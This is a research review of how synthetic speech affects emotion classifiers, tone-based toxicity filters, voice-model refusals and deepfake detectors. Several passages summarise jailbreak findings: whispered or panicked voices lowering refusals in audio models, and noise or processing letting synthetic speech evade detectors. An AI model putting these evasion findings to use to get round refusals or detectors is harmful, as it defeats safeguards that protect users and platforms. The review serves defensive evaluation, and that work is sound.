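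*RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that emotion classifiers rely on superficial cues. A text-to-speech system trained to raise an emotion classifier's score learned to add mouth clicks and harsh bursts on consonants such as "p", which the classifier scored highly but which made the speech sound worse. The researchers then made the classifier less confident and trained it on mixed and slightly distorted examples. Its accuracy on one collection of human speech rose from 64.4% to 81.7%, and listeners rated the resulting synthetic speech as more emotional and more natural.

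### Whether other models show the same gap

Ge and colleagues also tested two models they consider among the best available: C2SER, an open model for emotion recognition, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They write that both still show a significant gap between human and synthetic speech, but their percentages show something different.

| Model | Human IEMOCAP | Synthetic IEMOCAP | Human TESS | Synthetic TESS |
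|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion2vec | 71.3 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 15.3 |
| C2SER | 78.6 | 74.2 | 47.5 | 54.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.1 | 72.0 | 22.1 | 26.5 |

C2SER and Gemini did better on synthetic speech in three of the four comparisons, and in the fourth C2SER lost only 4.4 points. The very large gap appears only in the classifier built directly on Emotion2vec.

Even a model that uses Emotion2vec's speech representations won't necessarily have such a gap. *Steering Language Model to Stable Speech Emotion Recognition* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced C2SER, which has two encoders, Whisper's and a modified Emotion2vec. A language model combines their output and analyzes the words and the speaking style before it identifies an emotion.

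The Emotion2vec classifier was trained on human recordings from TESS, while C2SER's training data included IEMOCAP but not TESS. Much of the classifier's 84-point fall on TESS therefore reflects its exceptionally high starting score. It may have learned how the two actresses in TESS perform seven emotions, but little that applies to other speakers.

Emotion classifiers often fail in this way on human speech too. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained seven published classifiers twice, first with the same speakers in training and testing and then with different ones. Accuracy was 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points lower with new speakers. The largest drop, from 88.1% to 25.0%, was on a collection with only four speakers. A synthetic voice is usually a new speaker as well, which may explain some of the fall that Ge and colleagues measured. It can't explain all of it, though,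 because accuracy was only 34.6% when CosyVoice 2 had the actress's own recording to imitate.

The results for C2SER and Gemini also don't prove that models recognize emotion as well in synthetic speech as in human speech. The listeners had removed unclear synthetic clips but not unclear human ones, which made the synthetic test easier. Gemini's scores on TESS were so low that they could hardly fall further. On IEMOCAP, a model can infer much of the emotion from the words, which are the same in human and synthetic speech.

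### Emotion inferred from the words

Generative models, which answer in text or speech instead of choosing from fixed labels, often judge emotion from the words. Ge and colleagues tested Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o Audio on human speech. The models averaged 73.3% on two collections in which the words usually reveal the emotion, but 19.6%, barely better than guessing, on TESS and CREMA-D, where only the voice reveals it. Telling the models to ignore the words made no difference.

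The collections differ in more than their words, but better-controlled tests gave similar results. Corrêa and colleagues synthesized each of 104 sentences in four emotional tones, so that a sentence about being happy might sound angry. They told four open voice models to judge only the tone. When the sentence named an emotion, the models' answers matched the words 80% to 100% of the time and the tone 25% to 29%. A model that ignored the voice would match the tone 25% of the time, because each sentence came in four tones.

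Human speech gives similar results. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on recordings of actors saying neutral sentences with emotion. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the emotion in 34.9% of them and Qwen2.5-Omni in 34.0%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. When the researchers added transcripts, which expressed no emotion, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell to 19.8%.

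Voice models also tend to follow written text when it contradicts the voice. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) gave six models recordings along with text that contradicted the speaker's emotion, gender or sarcasm. On average, the models' answers matched the text in 78% of cases.

The models can detect tone. Peng and Nuchged applied linear probes to human speech with matched words, at the point where sound enters the language model. In three of their four models, the probes recognised four emotions with 69% to 92% accuracy. The fourth, Phi-4-Multimodal, lost much of the emotion before that point. In eight of the eleven combinations of model and task they could test fairly, the correct emotion or intonation was readable late in the language model. In seven of the eleven, the models used the sound less well than a written description of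 the same cue.

Training can make a model use the voice more. After Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni on labelled emotional speech, it scored 99.6% on the human recordings in TESS, where the words don't reveal the emotion. Without such training, how much a model uses the voice also depends on the recordings. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) examined speech whose words suggested the wrong emotion. When given the audio, GPT-Audio avoided that mistake in almost a quarter of these clips from a television series, but in only about 3% of those from another collection.

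A model that relies on words will tend to perform similarly on human and synthetic speech, because the words are the same in both. Gemini's steady results on IEMOCAP may therefore mean that it makes little use of how the voice sounds in either case.

### From synthetic voices to real ones

*I'm Fine, But My Voice Isn't* (Lee, April 2026) tests the opposite direction. It aims to help people who keep spoken diaries by detecting when their voice and words don't match. Its classifier sorts recordings into three types: positive words in a negative voice, negative words in a positive voice, and words and voice that match.

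Lee made 1,800 training and test clips with ElevenLabs' commercial synthesizer, using 100 sentences, three voices and tags such as "sad" or "cheerful". Each sentence appeared in all three emotion types, so a classifier could not identify the type from the words alone. The best classifier had an average F1 score across the types of 0.736, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.333. When Lee trained on two of the voices and tested on the third, the average was 0.655, so some of what the classifier learned carried over to a new synthetic voice.

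On real speech, the same classifier was close to guessing. The table compares its scores with those of random answers.

| Test speech | Language | F1 score | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clips | English | 0.736 | 0.333 |
| CMU-MOSEI, online videos | English | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| IEMOCAP, acted conversations | English | 0.362 | 0.333 |
| CH-SIMS | Chinese | 0.335 | 0.333 |

Lee's classifier uses a different speech encoder, WavLM, but the result doesn't establish that the failure extends beyond Emotion2vec, because the real recordings differ from the synthetic ones in much more than their source. Lee labelled the two English collections automatically by combining a text classifier's output with existing emotion labels, so some of the apparent errors may come from wrong labels. The Chinese collection, CH-SIMS, has human labels, but the classifier was trained only on English speech.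 Speech synthesized with a "sad" tag may also sound quite unlike a person hiding sadness.

The test also lacks a classifier trained on real speech, so it is impossible to tell whether the real recordings were hard for this classifier or would be hard for any. The reverse test by Ge and colleagues does have that control. Their classifier trained on synthetic speech scored 15.0% on human TESS recordings, while the one trained on human speech got 279 of the same 280 recordings right.

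## Harm carried by tone of voice

Emotion classifiers trained on human speech can fail on synthetic speech. The risk that a safety filter will fail in the same way depends mostly on whether it judges words or tone. A request for help with a fraud is harmful in any tone, but a politely worded threat or a mocking compliment is harmful because of its delivery. To detect that kind of harm, a filter has to judge tone, much as an emotion classifier does.

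### How far the emotion result should carry over

Some toxicity detectors closely resemble emotion classifiers. *Lightweight Toxicity Detection in Spoken Language* (2023) reports a test on IEMOCAP, the collection of acted conversations, in which angry and frustrated clips counted as toxic and happy and excited clips as harmless. Other detectors use the same encoders as emotion classifiers. For *ToxicTone* (2025), Luo, Lin and colleagues trained detectors for toxic Mandarin speech, several of them on the output of a version of Emotion2vec, the network behind the worst failures that Ge and colleagues found. A synthesizer also leaves the same traces in the audio whatever the classifier is meant to detect.

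Those traces matter because classifiers can learn shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious if it links the label to a feature irrelevant to the task. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (2023) describes classifiers that were supposed to detect Covid-19 in X-ray images but learned to tell X-ray machines apart. If the test images contain the same correlation, the classifier scores well, which hides the shortcut.

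Similar problems have occurred with synthetic data. Some fake-speech detectors relied on the length of the silence at the start of a clip, according to *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023). *From Fake to Real* (2023) found that adding synthetic images to real training data biased image classifiers towards the differences between real and synthetic images.

Synthetic speech may not weaken safety filters the way it weakened emotion recognition, mainly because most harmful requests are harmful in their words, which synthetic speech usually conveys clearly. When Ge and colleagues rebuilt human recordings with a synthesizer, emotion recognition got worse only when the software also chose how to deliver the line, and a filter that responds to the words does not depend on that delivery.

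The results in *ToxicTone* also suggest that emotion contributes little when the harm is in the words. Detectors found toxicity that came from specific words about equally well with every encoder. For toxicity in general, the detector that used only Emotion2vec had an F1 score of 48.0%, slightly below the 48.6% that flagging every clip would have scored. Adding Emotion2vec to features from the transcript raised the F1 score from 57.5% to 62.5%, but adding it to a general speech encoder did not improve the score.

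The way Luo and colleagues chose their clips favours harm carried by words over harm carried by tone. They started with 770,000 clips and kept about 52,000, nearly all because a text classifier had rated the transcript as probably toxic. This removed most speech that was hostile in tone but polite in wording before anyone listened to it. Almost 8,000 of the remaining clips are labelled for toxic words, and only about 560 for a threatening tone. Even for threatening tone, the best detector worked from the transcript.

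### Predictions for three kinds of filter

These arguments lead to different predictions for different filters. The table shows the predicted results when a filter built for human voices receives synthetic ones. Nobody has tested these predictions with matched recordings.

| Filter | Harm in the words | Harm in the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript filter | Little change, apart from transcription errors | Misses most of it in both kinds of voice |
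| Sound-based filter for harmful requests | Small or moderate change | Misses most of it, unless the training labels took tone into account |
| Classifier of hostile tone | Outside its task | Possibly a large drop in accuracy |

A transcript filter cannot make up for the missing sound by using a better language model. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested how well models could predict how strongly an audiobook reader had stressed each word, on a three-level scale. The best text model was right for 68.8% of words and the best speech model for 84.7%. Larger text models barely improved on smaller ones. Two people reading the same text agreed on only 63.8% of words, so the text doesn't determine how somebody will say it.

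Harmful requests get past voice models' own refusals about as often in synthetic speech as in human speech, which suggests that using a synthetic voice would also make little difference to sound-based filters. But a filter is often a small classifier with far less training than a voice model, so it may depend more on superficial features of the sound.

A classifier of hostile tone could make errors on kinds of speech it wasn't trained on. One trained on synthetic anger might miss anger in human voices, while one trained on human speech might miss hostility in a synthetic voice or mistake a calm one for hostile.

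### A dataset with labels for words and tone

*Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest test of this kind of harm. Its dataset, ToxiAlert-Bench, contains 32,561 English clips, about 61 hours in total. People spoke 19,745 of the clips and a synthesizer produced the other 12,816. Each toxic clip is labeled by whether the harm lies in the words, the tone or both, and by one of seven categories, such as sarcasm, horror or discrimination. The dataset covers speech that is unpleasant or offensive to listeners, so a detector trained on it would not replace a filter for harmful requests.

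The human clips come from eight existing speech collections. Two voice models screened nearly 297,000 recordings for harm, and people reviewed the results. One model was a version of Qwen2-Audio, which is poor at naming tones of voice, so the screening probably missed some clips in which harmless words were spoken in a hostile tone.

To get more examples of harmful tone, Ba and colleagues had GPT-4o write sentences that were harmless as text but suggested sarcasm, horror or sexual tension. They used a commercial synthesizer to turn these into speech, with character voices chosen to make the delivery toxic. They also synthesized an equal number of harmless clips, partly to keep a detector from classifying every synthetic voice as toxic. Two experts labelled all the clips independently, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.82.

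*Beyond Content* does not give the number of human and synthetic clips for each kind of harm. Its other counts imply the numbers below if every toxic synthetic clip has the "tone only" label, which is how the researchers designed them.

| Voice | Safe | Harm in the words, or in both | Harm in the tone only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 9,921 | 9,504 | 320 |
| Synthetic | 6,408 | 0 | 6,408 |

About 95% of the clips with harm only in the tone are therefore synthetic, and every clip with harmful words is human.

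### The source of a clip as a shortcut

About half the synthetic clips and about half the non-synthetic clips are toxic, so knowing whether a clip is synthetic doesn't help a detector identify toxicity. Among toxic clips, however, the kind of voice almost completely determines where the harm lies.

Suppose that a program can only distinguish synthetic speech from human speech. It receives the 16,232 toxic clips, labels every synthetic one "tone only" and every human one "words or both". The share it gets right is

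$$\frac{6{,}408 + 9{,}504}{16{,}232} \approx 0.98$$

The program would score 98% without detecting any hostility. It would find 95% of the clips whose harm is only in the tone, but none of the 320 such clips spoken by people. On a gaming platform where all the players use their own voices, it would miss every case of harmless words said in a hostile tone.

This shortcut is not enough once the safe clips are included. A program that labelled every synthetic clip as harmful in tone would be wrong about half of them and would have an F1 score of about 58% for harm in the tone. ToxiAlert, the detector that Ba and colleagues built, scored 83.3%, so it must have learned more than whether a clip is synthetic.

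It is unclear what else the detector learned. It may have learned to recognise a sarcastic or frightening delivery. But the researchers had chosen particular character voices for the toxic lines, so it could have learned those voices instead. It could also have learned the wording, since a sentence written to create dread differs from a neutral one even if neither is toxic as text. Ruling out both alternatives would require each character to speak the same sentences in both a toxic and a harmless tone.

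### The detector's results

ToxiAlert uses wav2vec 2.0, a general speech encoder, with one classifier for where the harm lies and another for its category. Ba and colleagues adapted this design from research on detecting fake speech. An encoder that detects fake speech well can easily pick up traces of synthesis, so it is a realistic concern that ToxiAlert uses those traces as a shortcut for identifying harm.

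The table compares ToxiAlert with other systems on the test clips. All figures are percentages. DeToxy is an earlier detector that classifies speech only as toxic or non-toxic, and Yidun is a commercial moderation service from the Chinese company NetEase.

| System | Accuracy, toxic or safe | Accuracy, category | F1 score, harm in the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiAlert | 86.3 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| DeToxy | 85.7 | – | – |
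| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4 | 70.8 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 64.5 | 61.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 60.4 | 55.2 | 3.8 |
| Yidun | 50.5 | – | – |

Only ToxiAlert and DeToxy had been trained on this dataset, which gave them a large advantage. They separated toxic from safe clips almost equally well. Yidun flagged hardly any clips, and its score of 50.5% is about what a system would get by calling every clip safe.

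Ba and colleagues reported how often ToxiAlert chose the right category when the harm was only in the tone, but they did not score human and synthetic clips separately. The table shows those results beside the share of clips with harm only in the tone that are synthetic.

| Category | Synthetic share of tone-only clips (%) | ToxiAlert's accuracy on tone-only clips (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 91.0 | 91.6 |
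| Horror | 96.7 | 97.6 |
| Sexual | 98.6 | 98.1 |

The two columns are very similar. A detector that got every synthetic clip right and every human clip wrong would have almost exactly these accuracies. ToxiAlert could therefore have achieved its high scores while failing on nearly every human clip with a harmful tone. Three figures aren't enough to prove this, and the test clips may have a slightly different mix from the whole dataset.

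ToxiAlert also did much worse on the other toxic clips in these categories, which are all human speech. Its overall results imply that it correctly categorized only about 30% of the other sarcastic clips and about half of the other horror and sexual clips. This gap is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because the harm in those clips is at least partly in the words, which the encoder may represent less well than tone.

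A further test used 2,035 clips from DeToxy-B, an older collection of human speech. ToxiAlert caught 80.9% of the toxic clips, compared with 48.5% for GPT-4o Audio. However, the reported scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 36% of the harmless clips, compared with 10% for GPT-4o Audio. DeToxy-B's labels depend only on the words, so the test does not measure how well either model detects hostile tone in human voices.

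Anyone with the dataset could check for the shortcut, because each clip is labeled as real or synthetic. The test set should contain roughly 60 real clips in which only the tone is harmful, which is enough to reveal a complete failure but too few to measure accuracy precisely.

### Responding to a tone without naming it

Voice models are poor at naming emotions from tone alone, yet tone changes how often some of them refuse. In PJ-Break, for example, whispering made Qwen2-Audio much less likely to refuse. But in *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the same model identified only 1.2% of whispered recordings as whispers when asked to describe their tone.

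Koduru and colleagues used recordings of four people saying the same sentences in seven styles. Qwen2-Audio identified the right style 19.7% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Its answers depended mostly on the words, and it labeled "Go to hell!" as angry or disgusted in six of the seven styles. Yet a linear probe could identify the style with 78% to 80% accuracy throughout the model's language layers, so the model's answers barely used the style information those layers contained.

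Qwen2.5-Omni, which has a very similar encoder, named the right style 53.7% of the time and identified 93.9% of the whispers. Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference to its training, because Qwen2.5-Omni also learned to produce speech, and information about delivery is useful for that task.

One way to resolve the contradiction is that naming a tone and refusing a request use the same internal information differently. Let $h$ be a model's activations for a request in a calm voice and $d$ the change that a panicked voice causes. In a simplified model, the tendency to refuse is

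$$r = w \cdot (h + d) = w \cdot h + w \cdot d$$

Here $w$ is the direction linked to refusal, and the model refuses if $r$ is above zero. Suppose $r$ is 0.4 when the request is spoken calmly, and a panicked voice lowers it by 0.7. Then $r$ is −0.3, and the model answers the request. If the model is asked to name the tone, the panicked voice might add 0.7 to its score for "panicked". But if the words had already given "neutral" a lead of 2, the model would still say "neutral", even though the tone had stopped it from refusing.

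This explanation is an interpretation, but each part has some support. Qian and Li measured a similar fall along a refusal direction in Qwen2-Audio. When Peng and Nuchged added the average difference between angry and neutral speech to Qwen2.5-Omni's activations, the share of angry clips that the model classed as angry rose from 37% to 100%. Strong changes of this kind also made the models misclassify some clips, so the added signal biased their answers without improving their ability to recognize emotion.

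Text models have a similar gap between the information they encode and the answers they give. In the study of emphasis, a probe on Qwen3.8 27B predicted the right emphasis level for 66.7% of words, but the model was right for only 58.6% when asked. Adding 500 examples to the prompt raised the model's accuracy to only 62.0%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis cite earlier work that found comparable gaps for grammar and for whether a statement is true.

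If tone affects refusals as a side effect, the same tone could increase refusals in one model, or even one set of recordings, and reduce them in another, which would fit the inconsistent results. In the emotion study by Feng and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio failed to refuse 6.9% of neutral requests but only 3.0% of angry ones, the opposite of PJ-Break's result. MiniCPM-o-2.6 failed to refuse 5.2% of neutral requests and 23.7% of angry ones.

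A direct test would remove the model's internal signal for panic while it processes a harmful request spoken in a panicked voice. If the model went back to refusing, the signal was probably suppressing refusals. If the model still complied, the more likely cause would be misheard words or some other feature of the recording.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether filters for hostile tone work on both human and synthetic voices, researchers need hostile and neutral versions of the same lines, with each version both recorded by people and synthesized. The words should be harmless, so that only the tone makes a clip hostile. Each synthetic voice should be a clone of one of the speakers, and the synthetic clips should have background noise and sound quality similar to those of the human recordings.

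Listeners would have to confirm the tone of every clip without knowing the intended tone or whether the voice was synthetic. Ge and colleagues had listeners check only the synthetic clips. Feng and colleagues were stricter and let people label clips only after they had identified the emotion and intensity of human recordings with at least 95% accuracy. Such checks take a lot of work. Ge and colleagues had 40,000 labelled human clips for training but only 4,000 synthetic ones after removing those with weak emotion.

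The nearest existing dataset is probably *SynHate* (Ranjan, Pipariya and colleagues, 2025), which covers 37 languages. It has four classes: real normal, fake normal, real hateful and fake hateful speech, so errors can be measured separately for real and fake voices. However, it draws on MuTox and another collection of abusive speech, ADIMA, and does not compare the same words in hostile and neutral tones. *SynHate* also reports that detectors still struggle to generalise from one collection to another.

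Researchers could use the four matched versions to train one classifier on human clips, one on synthetic clips and one on both, then report missed hostility and false alarms for each kind of voice. The classifier trained on human clips would be responding to the synthetic voice rather than its tone if it flagged neutral synthetic clips, and would have failed to generalise to synthetic speech if it missed clips that listeners found hostile.

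Researchers could help explain such a failure by adding a fifth version, made by passing each human recording through the last two stages of a synthesizer, as Ge and colleagues did. This keeps the person's performance but replaces the sound. If a classifier worked on these rebuilt clips but failed on fully synthetic ones, the likely cause would be how the synthesizer renders hostility, and removing traces of the vocoder would not fix the failure.

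## Refusing synthetic voices altogether

The simplest defence against harmful requests in synthetic speech would be to refuse all synthetic speech. A detector would check every call, and the system would block any voice that seemed synthetic, whatever the request. This would work only if detectors rarely mistook people for machines and a synthetic voice were a good sign of a harmful request. The best detectors now come close to meeting the first condition on clean recordings, but the second is much more doubtful.

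### What detectors pick up

Most detectors are built like sound-based safety filters, but developers train the classifier on recordings labelled as human or synthetic instead of harmful or harmless. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions of this design. One uses Whisper's encoder. SSL-AASIST checks whether different frequencies and moments in a clip fit together. XLS-R-SLS combines all 24 layers of its encoder, because early layers preserve small acoustic flaws and later ones reflect more abstract problems, such as unnatural intonation.

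Some of the most useful traces of synthesis are outside the speech itself. In *Listening Between the Lines*, Salvi, Balcha and colleagues (2024) split recordings into speech and background noise and trained the same kind of detector on each. On a collection outside the training data, the detector trained on noise had a balanced accuracy of 71%, and the one trained on speech had 54%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of synthetic clips caught and the share of human clips passed, so guessing scores 50%. They attribute the difference to developers building synthesizers to imitate voices and paying less attention to the rest of the signal. In earlier work, they had found that the most informative frequencies were above 6,000 Hz, where there is almost no speech.

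Ordinary processing can remove such traces. MP3 compression cut the noise detector's accuracy by about 15% but hardly affected the speech detector. A traditional phone line carries only about 300 to 3,400 Hz, so it removes everything above 6,000 Hz.

### Equal error rate

As with a safety filter, the choice of threshold trades false alarms against misses. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold $\tau^*$ where the two kinds of error are equally common:

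$$\text{equal error rate} = \frac{\text{human clips flagged at } \tau^*}{\text{all human clips}} = \frac{\text{synthetic clips missed at } \tau^*}{\text{all synthetic clips}}$$

A perfect detector has an equal error rate of zero, and guessing gives 50%. But *FairSSD* (2024), a study of bias in detectors, points out that finding $\tau^*$, the threshold at which the two error rates are equal, requires knowing which test clips are synthetic. A company has to choose its threshold in advance, so its two error rates may be far from equal.

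Chen and Koppisetti (2026), in *Too Emotional to Be Fake?*, compared synthetic speech that kept one emotion with synthetic speech that changed emotion partway through. With the threshold fixed, the detector XLS-R-SLS missed 6.8 percentage points more of the speech that changed emotion, although its equal error rate rose by only 1.1 points.

### Three recent synthesizers

For their January 2026 study, Singh and colleagues had three recent text-to-speech systems each speak the same 4,000 lines of everyday dialogue, making 12,000 clips. The table shows equal error rates in percent. The figure in brackets is the percentage of human speech that the detector flags when its threshold lets through only 1% of the synthetic speech.

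| Detector | Dia2 | Maya1 | MeloTTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-based | 27.2 (67.7) | 36.0 (55.2) | 17.1 (27.2) |
| XLS-R-SLS | 7.1 (16.0) | 17.6 (62.6) | 27.1 (85.3) |
| SSL-AASIST | 9.2 (17.1) | 19.6 (73.6) | 23.3 (50.4) |

The Whisper-based detector did best on MeloTTS, the system on which the other two did worst. A company that tested detectors on only one synthesizer could easily choose one that works badly on another. Even in the most favourable pairing, XLS-R-SLS on Dia2, catching 99% of the synthetic speech would mean wrongly flagging 16% of people.

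Singh and colleagues work for UncovAI, which sells its own detector. They report F1 scores of 98.5% to 99.9% for it on the three systems, but no equal error rates. They also say little about the human recordings in the test, which affect the results as much as the synthetic ones do.

### The SAFE Challenge

*Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter test, in which the competing teams never had access to the clips. Teams submitted their detectors, the organisers ran them offline, and the teams received only accuracy scores for part of the data. Twelve teams made more than 700 submissions in the first round.

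The human speech came from 21 sources, including podcasts, phone calls, old radio programmes and audiobooks, in several languages. The organisers mention 21,000 clips and 17 synthesizers in their summary, but list only 13 synthesizers in their detailed tables. The clip total is also larger than the number of different recordings, apparently because it counts the same 4,200 human clips once for each of three tasks.

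The organisers left the synthetic speech unaltered in the first task, applied common processing such as compression in the second, and disguised the speech with background noise and other changes in the third. The table shows the results of the best team, from the Politecnico di Milano.

| Synthetic speech | Synthetic clips caught | Human clips wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
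| Unaltered | 79% | 5% | 87% |
| Processed | 67% | 7% | 80% |
| Disguised | 39% | 8% | 66% |

The organisers altered only the synthetic clips, so the challenge shows that processing helps synthetic speech escape detection, but not whether it also makes detectors mistake more human speech for synthetic speech.

The scores that teams received during the competition covered seven of the 13 synthesizers. Trapeznikov and colleagues call the difference in performance between these and the other six "not drastic". For the best team, balanced accuracy fell from about 91% on the first group to 82% on the second. Both figures use the same false alarm rate, so the whole drop comes from missed synthetic speech. The team caught about 87% of clips from the first group and 70% from the second. It caught nearly everything from ElevenLabs but only about 41% of clips from Edge, which was in the second group.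 Some of the six synthesizers in that group may have been harder to detect, and the teams may have trained on others among them.

False alarm rates also varied by source. Judging by its scores, the best team's detector wrongly flagged about 55% of clips from one collection of Arabic speech, but no more than about 10% from any other source.

### Newer detectors

Results on clean English speech have improved quickly. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* scores detectors on 4,524 clips whose labels the company keeps secret. In June 2026, four of 16 systems were at least 95% accurate. By the end of October, 13 of 28 were, according to Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. They work for Neural Defend, whose two detectors each made three errors. Nine of the 11 free, downloadable detectors scored between 48% and 63%,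 little better than guessing.

Neural Defend's result is impressive, but the test is narrow. All the human speech comes from three well-known public collections, so a detector could do well partly by recognising those recordings. Podonos has also made phone-quality versions of the clips, but had published no results for them by the October release.

*RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real conditions by applying noise, echo, compression and other changes to both human and synthetic speech. Its 102,726 test clips covered ten current synthesizers and four languages, two of them in two regional varieties. The best team had an equal error rate of 5.1%, compared with 42.6% for an older open detector. A newer system, *Teffic-Audio* (2026), reached 1.5% across 14 public test sets.

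King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, identifies two fundamental difficulties: new kinds of synthesizer will keep appearing, and every detector will flag some genuine speech. The recent results are consistent with this, but also show that error rates can be very low under favourable conditions.

### A million calls

How much false alarms matter depends on how many callers are human. As an illustration, suppose that a service receives a million calls, of which 2% use a synthetic voice, and that its detector catches 90% of synthetic voices and wrongly flags 3% of people. It blocks

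$$0.90 \times 20{,}000 = 18{,}000 \text{ synthetic calls} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.03 \times 980{,}000 = 29{,}400 \text{ human calls}$$

About 62% of the blocked callers are people, even though the detector correctly identifies most of both human and synthetic calls. The table shows the same calculation with error rates from the tests above.

| Detector | Synthetic calls blocked | Human calls blocked | Human share of blocked calls |
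|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 18,000 | 29,400 | 62% |
| Best SAFE team, unaltered speech | 15,800 | 49,000 | 76% |
| Best RADAR team, at its equal error rate | 19,000 | 50,000 | 72% |
| Neural Defend on Podonos | about 20,000 | about 1,000 | 5% |

Other evidence suggests that a false-alarm rate of a few percent is realistic for many detectors, though false alarms would be a small problem if Neural Defend's rates held on real calls. In *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026), one commercial detector flagged 4 of 100 genuine clips, and 13 of the 100 after the researchers added an inaudible watermark of a kind that some synthesizers use. In *Zero-Shot Temporal Localisation of Audio Deepfakes in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (2026), two detectors flagged 1.7% and 0.4% of the seconds in genuine conversations. The share of whole calls with at least one flagged second would be higher.

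Detection errors would also affect some people more than others. In *FairSSD*, the average equal error rate of six older detectors was 5.3% on a standard test and 36.3% when the human speech came from people who stutter. Those recordings came from a different collection, so sound quality may explain part of the increase.

Detectors might also wrongly flag emotional callers more often. Chen and Koppisetti found that two detectors flagged 19 to 24 percentage points more human recordings as synthetic when the speaker's emotion changed. However, both detectors were already worse than guessing on that collection, and other detectors showed the opposite effect, so this is weak evidence about the products companies buy today.

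### Why blocking misses its target

Even a perfect detector of synthetic speech would not identify harmful requests, because many synthetic voices have legitimate uses. Some people cannot speak and rely on a device to speak for them. King traces the term "voice cloning" to work that gave synthetic voices to people with motor neurone disease, which can take away the ability to speak. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) is about how well AI-generated voices fit the cultural and linguistic identity of people who use communication aids. A ban on synthetic speech would stop these people from using the service by voice.

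A detector that worked as intended would also block software agents making legitimate calls, for example to book a table or change an appointment for a customer. Luong and colleagues list conversational agents and accessibility among the benefits of synthetic speech. The detector would also block any callers who hide their identity with voice anonymisation software, because that software produces synthetic speech too.

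Anyone can also make a harmful request in their own voice. In JALMBench, harmful requests succeeded about as often in human voices as in synthetic ones. Suppose that one call in a thousand is harmful, whether the voice is human or synthetic. In the illustrative example, the detector would then block 47 of every 1,000 harmful calls: 18 in synthetic voices and 29 in human voices that it mistook for synthetic. Since the detector also blocks 4.7% of all calls, the service would stop as many harmful calls by blocking the same number of calls at random.

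The calculation changes if attackers prefer synthetic voices, which is plausible because text-to-speech makes it easy to try repeatedly. If half of the harmful calls were synthetic, the detector would block about 465 of the 1,000. But attackers could respond by speaking for themselves or by disguising the synthetic speech, and the best SAFE team caught only 39% of disguised clips. Many legitimate users of synthetic voices cannot switch to their own voice, and they have no reason to disguise the synthetic one.

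### Where detection can help

Detection is more useful when the danger is impersonation. If a bank identifies customers by voice, someone could try to pass that check with a clone of a customer's voice. King describes speaker verification systems as highly vulnerable to synthetic speech and in need of a separate countermeasure. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), which concerns forensic voice examiners, supports this view, since comparing voices is not enough when a cloned voice can match the right speaker. Even here, a synthetic voice does not prove fraud, because a customer with motor neurone disease might be using a clone of their own voice.

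A bank could therefore respond to a detector's alarm by asking for other proof of identity. In the illustrative example, an alarm raises the chance that a voice is synthetic from 2% to 38%, which justifies another security question but not hanging up. Asking an employee to listen would be less reliable. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Selvarajan et al., 2026), a large listening study, found that people identified current synthetic speech as fake only about 69% of the time.

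Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, argue that detectors should play a supporting role in high-stakes decisions, alongside other evidence such as records of where a recording came from and credentials that show a caller is a person. They grouped earlier test results by the type of human speech and the age of the synthesizer, and found that newer synthesizers lacked the flaws that detectors rely on and that conversational speech was the hardest to protect.

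A detector could support the safety filter without blocking anyone. If the filter needs a separate threshold for synthetic voices, the system could use the detector to decide when to apply it. The detector could also help identify an account that repeats a refused request in different synthetic voices, so that the system can limit retries more strictly. Both uses would tolerate some detection errors, because an error alone would not shut anyone out. The detector studies measured only how well systems recognise synthetic speech, so they don't show whether either use would stop more harmful requests.
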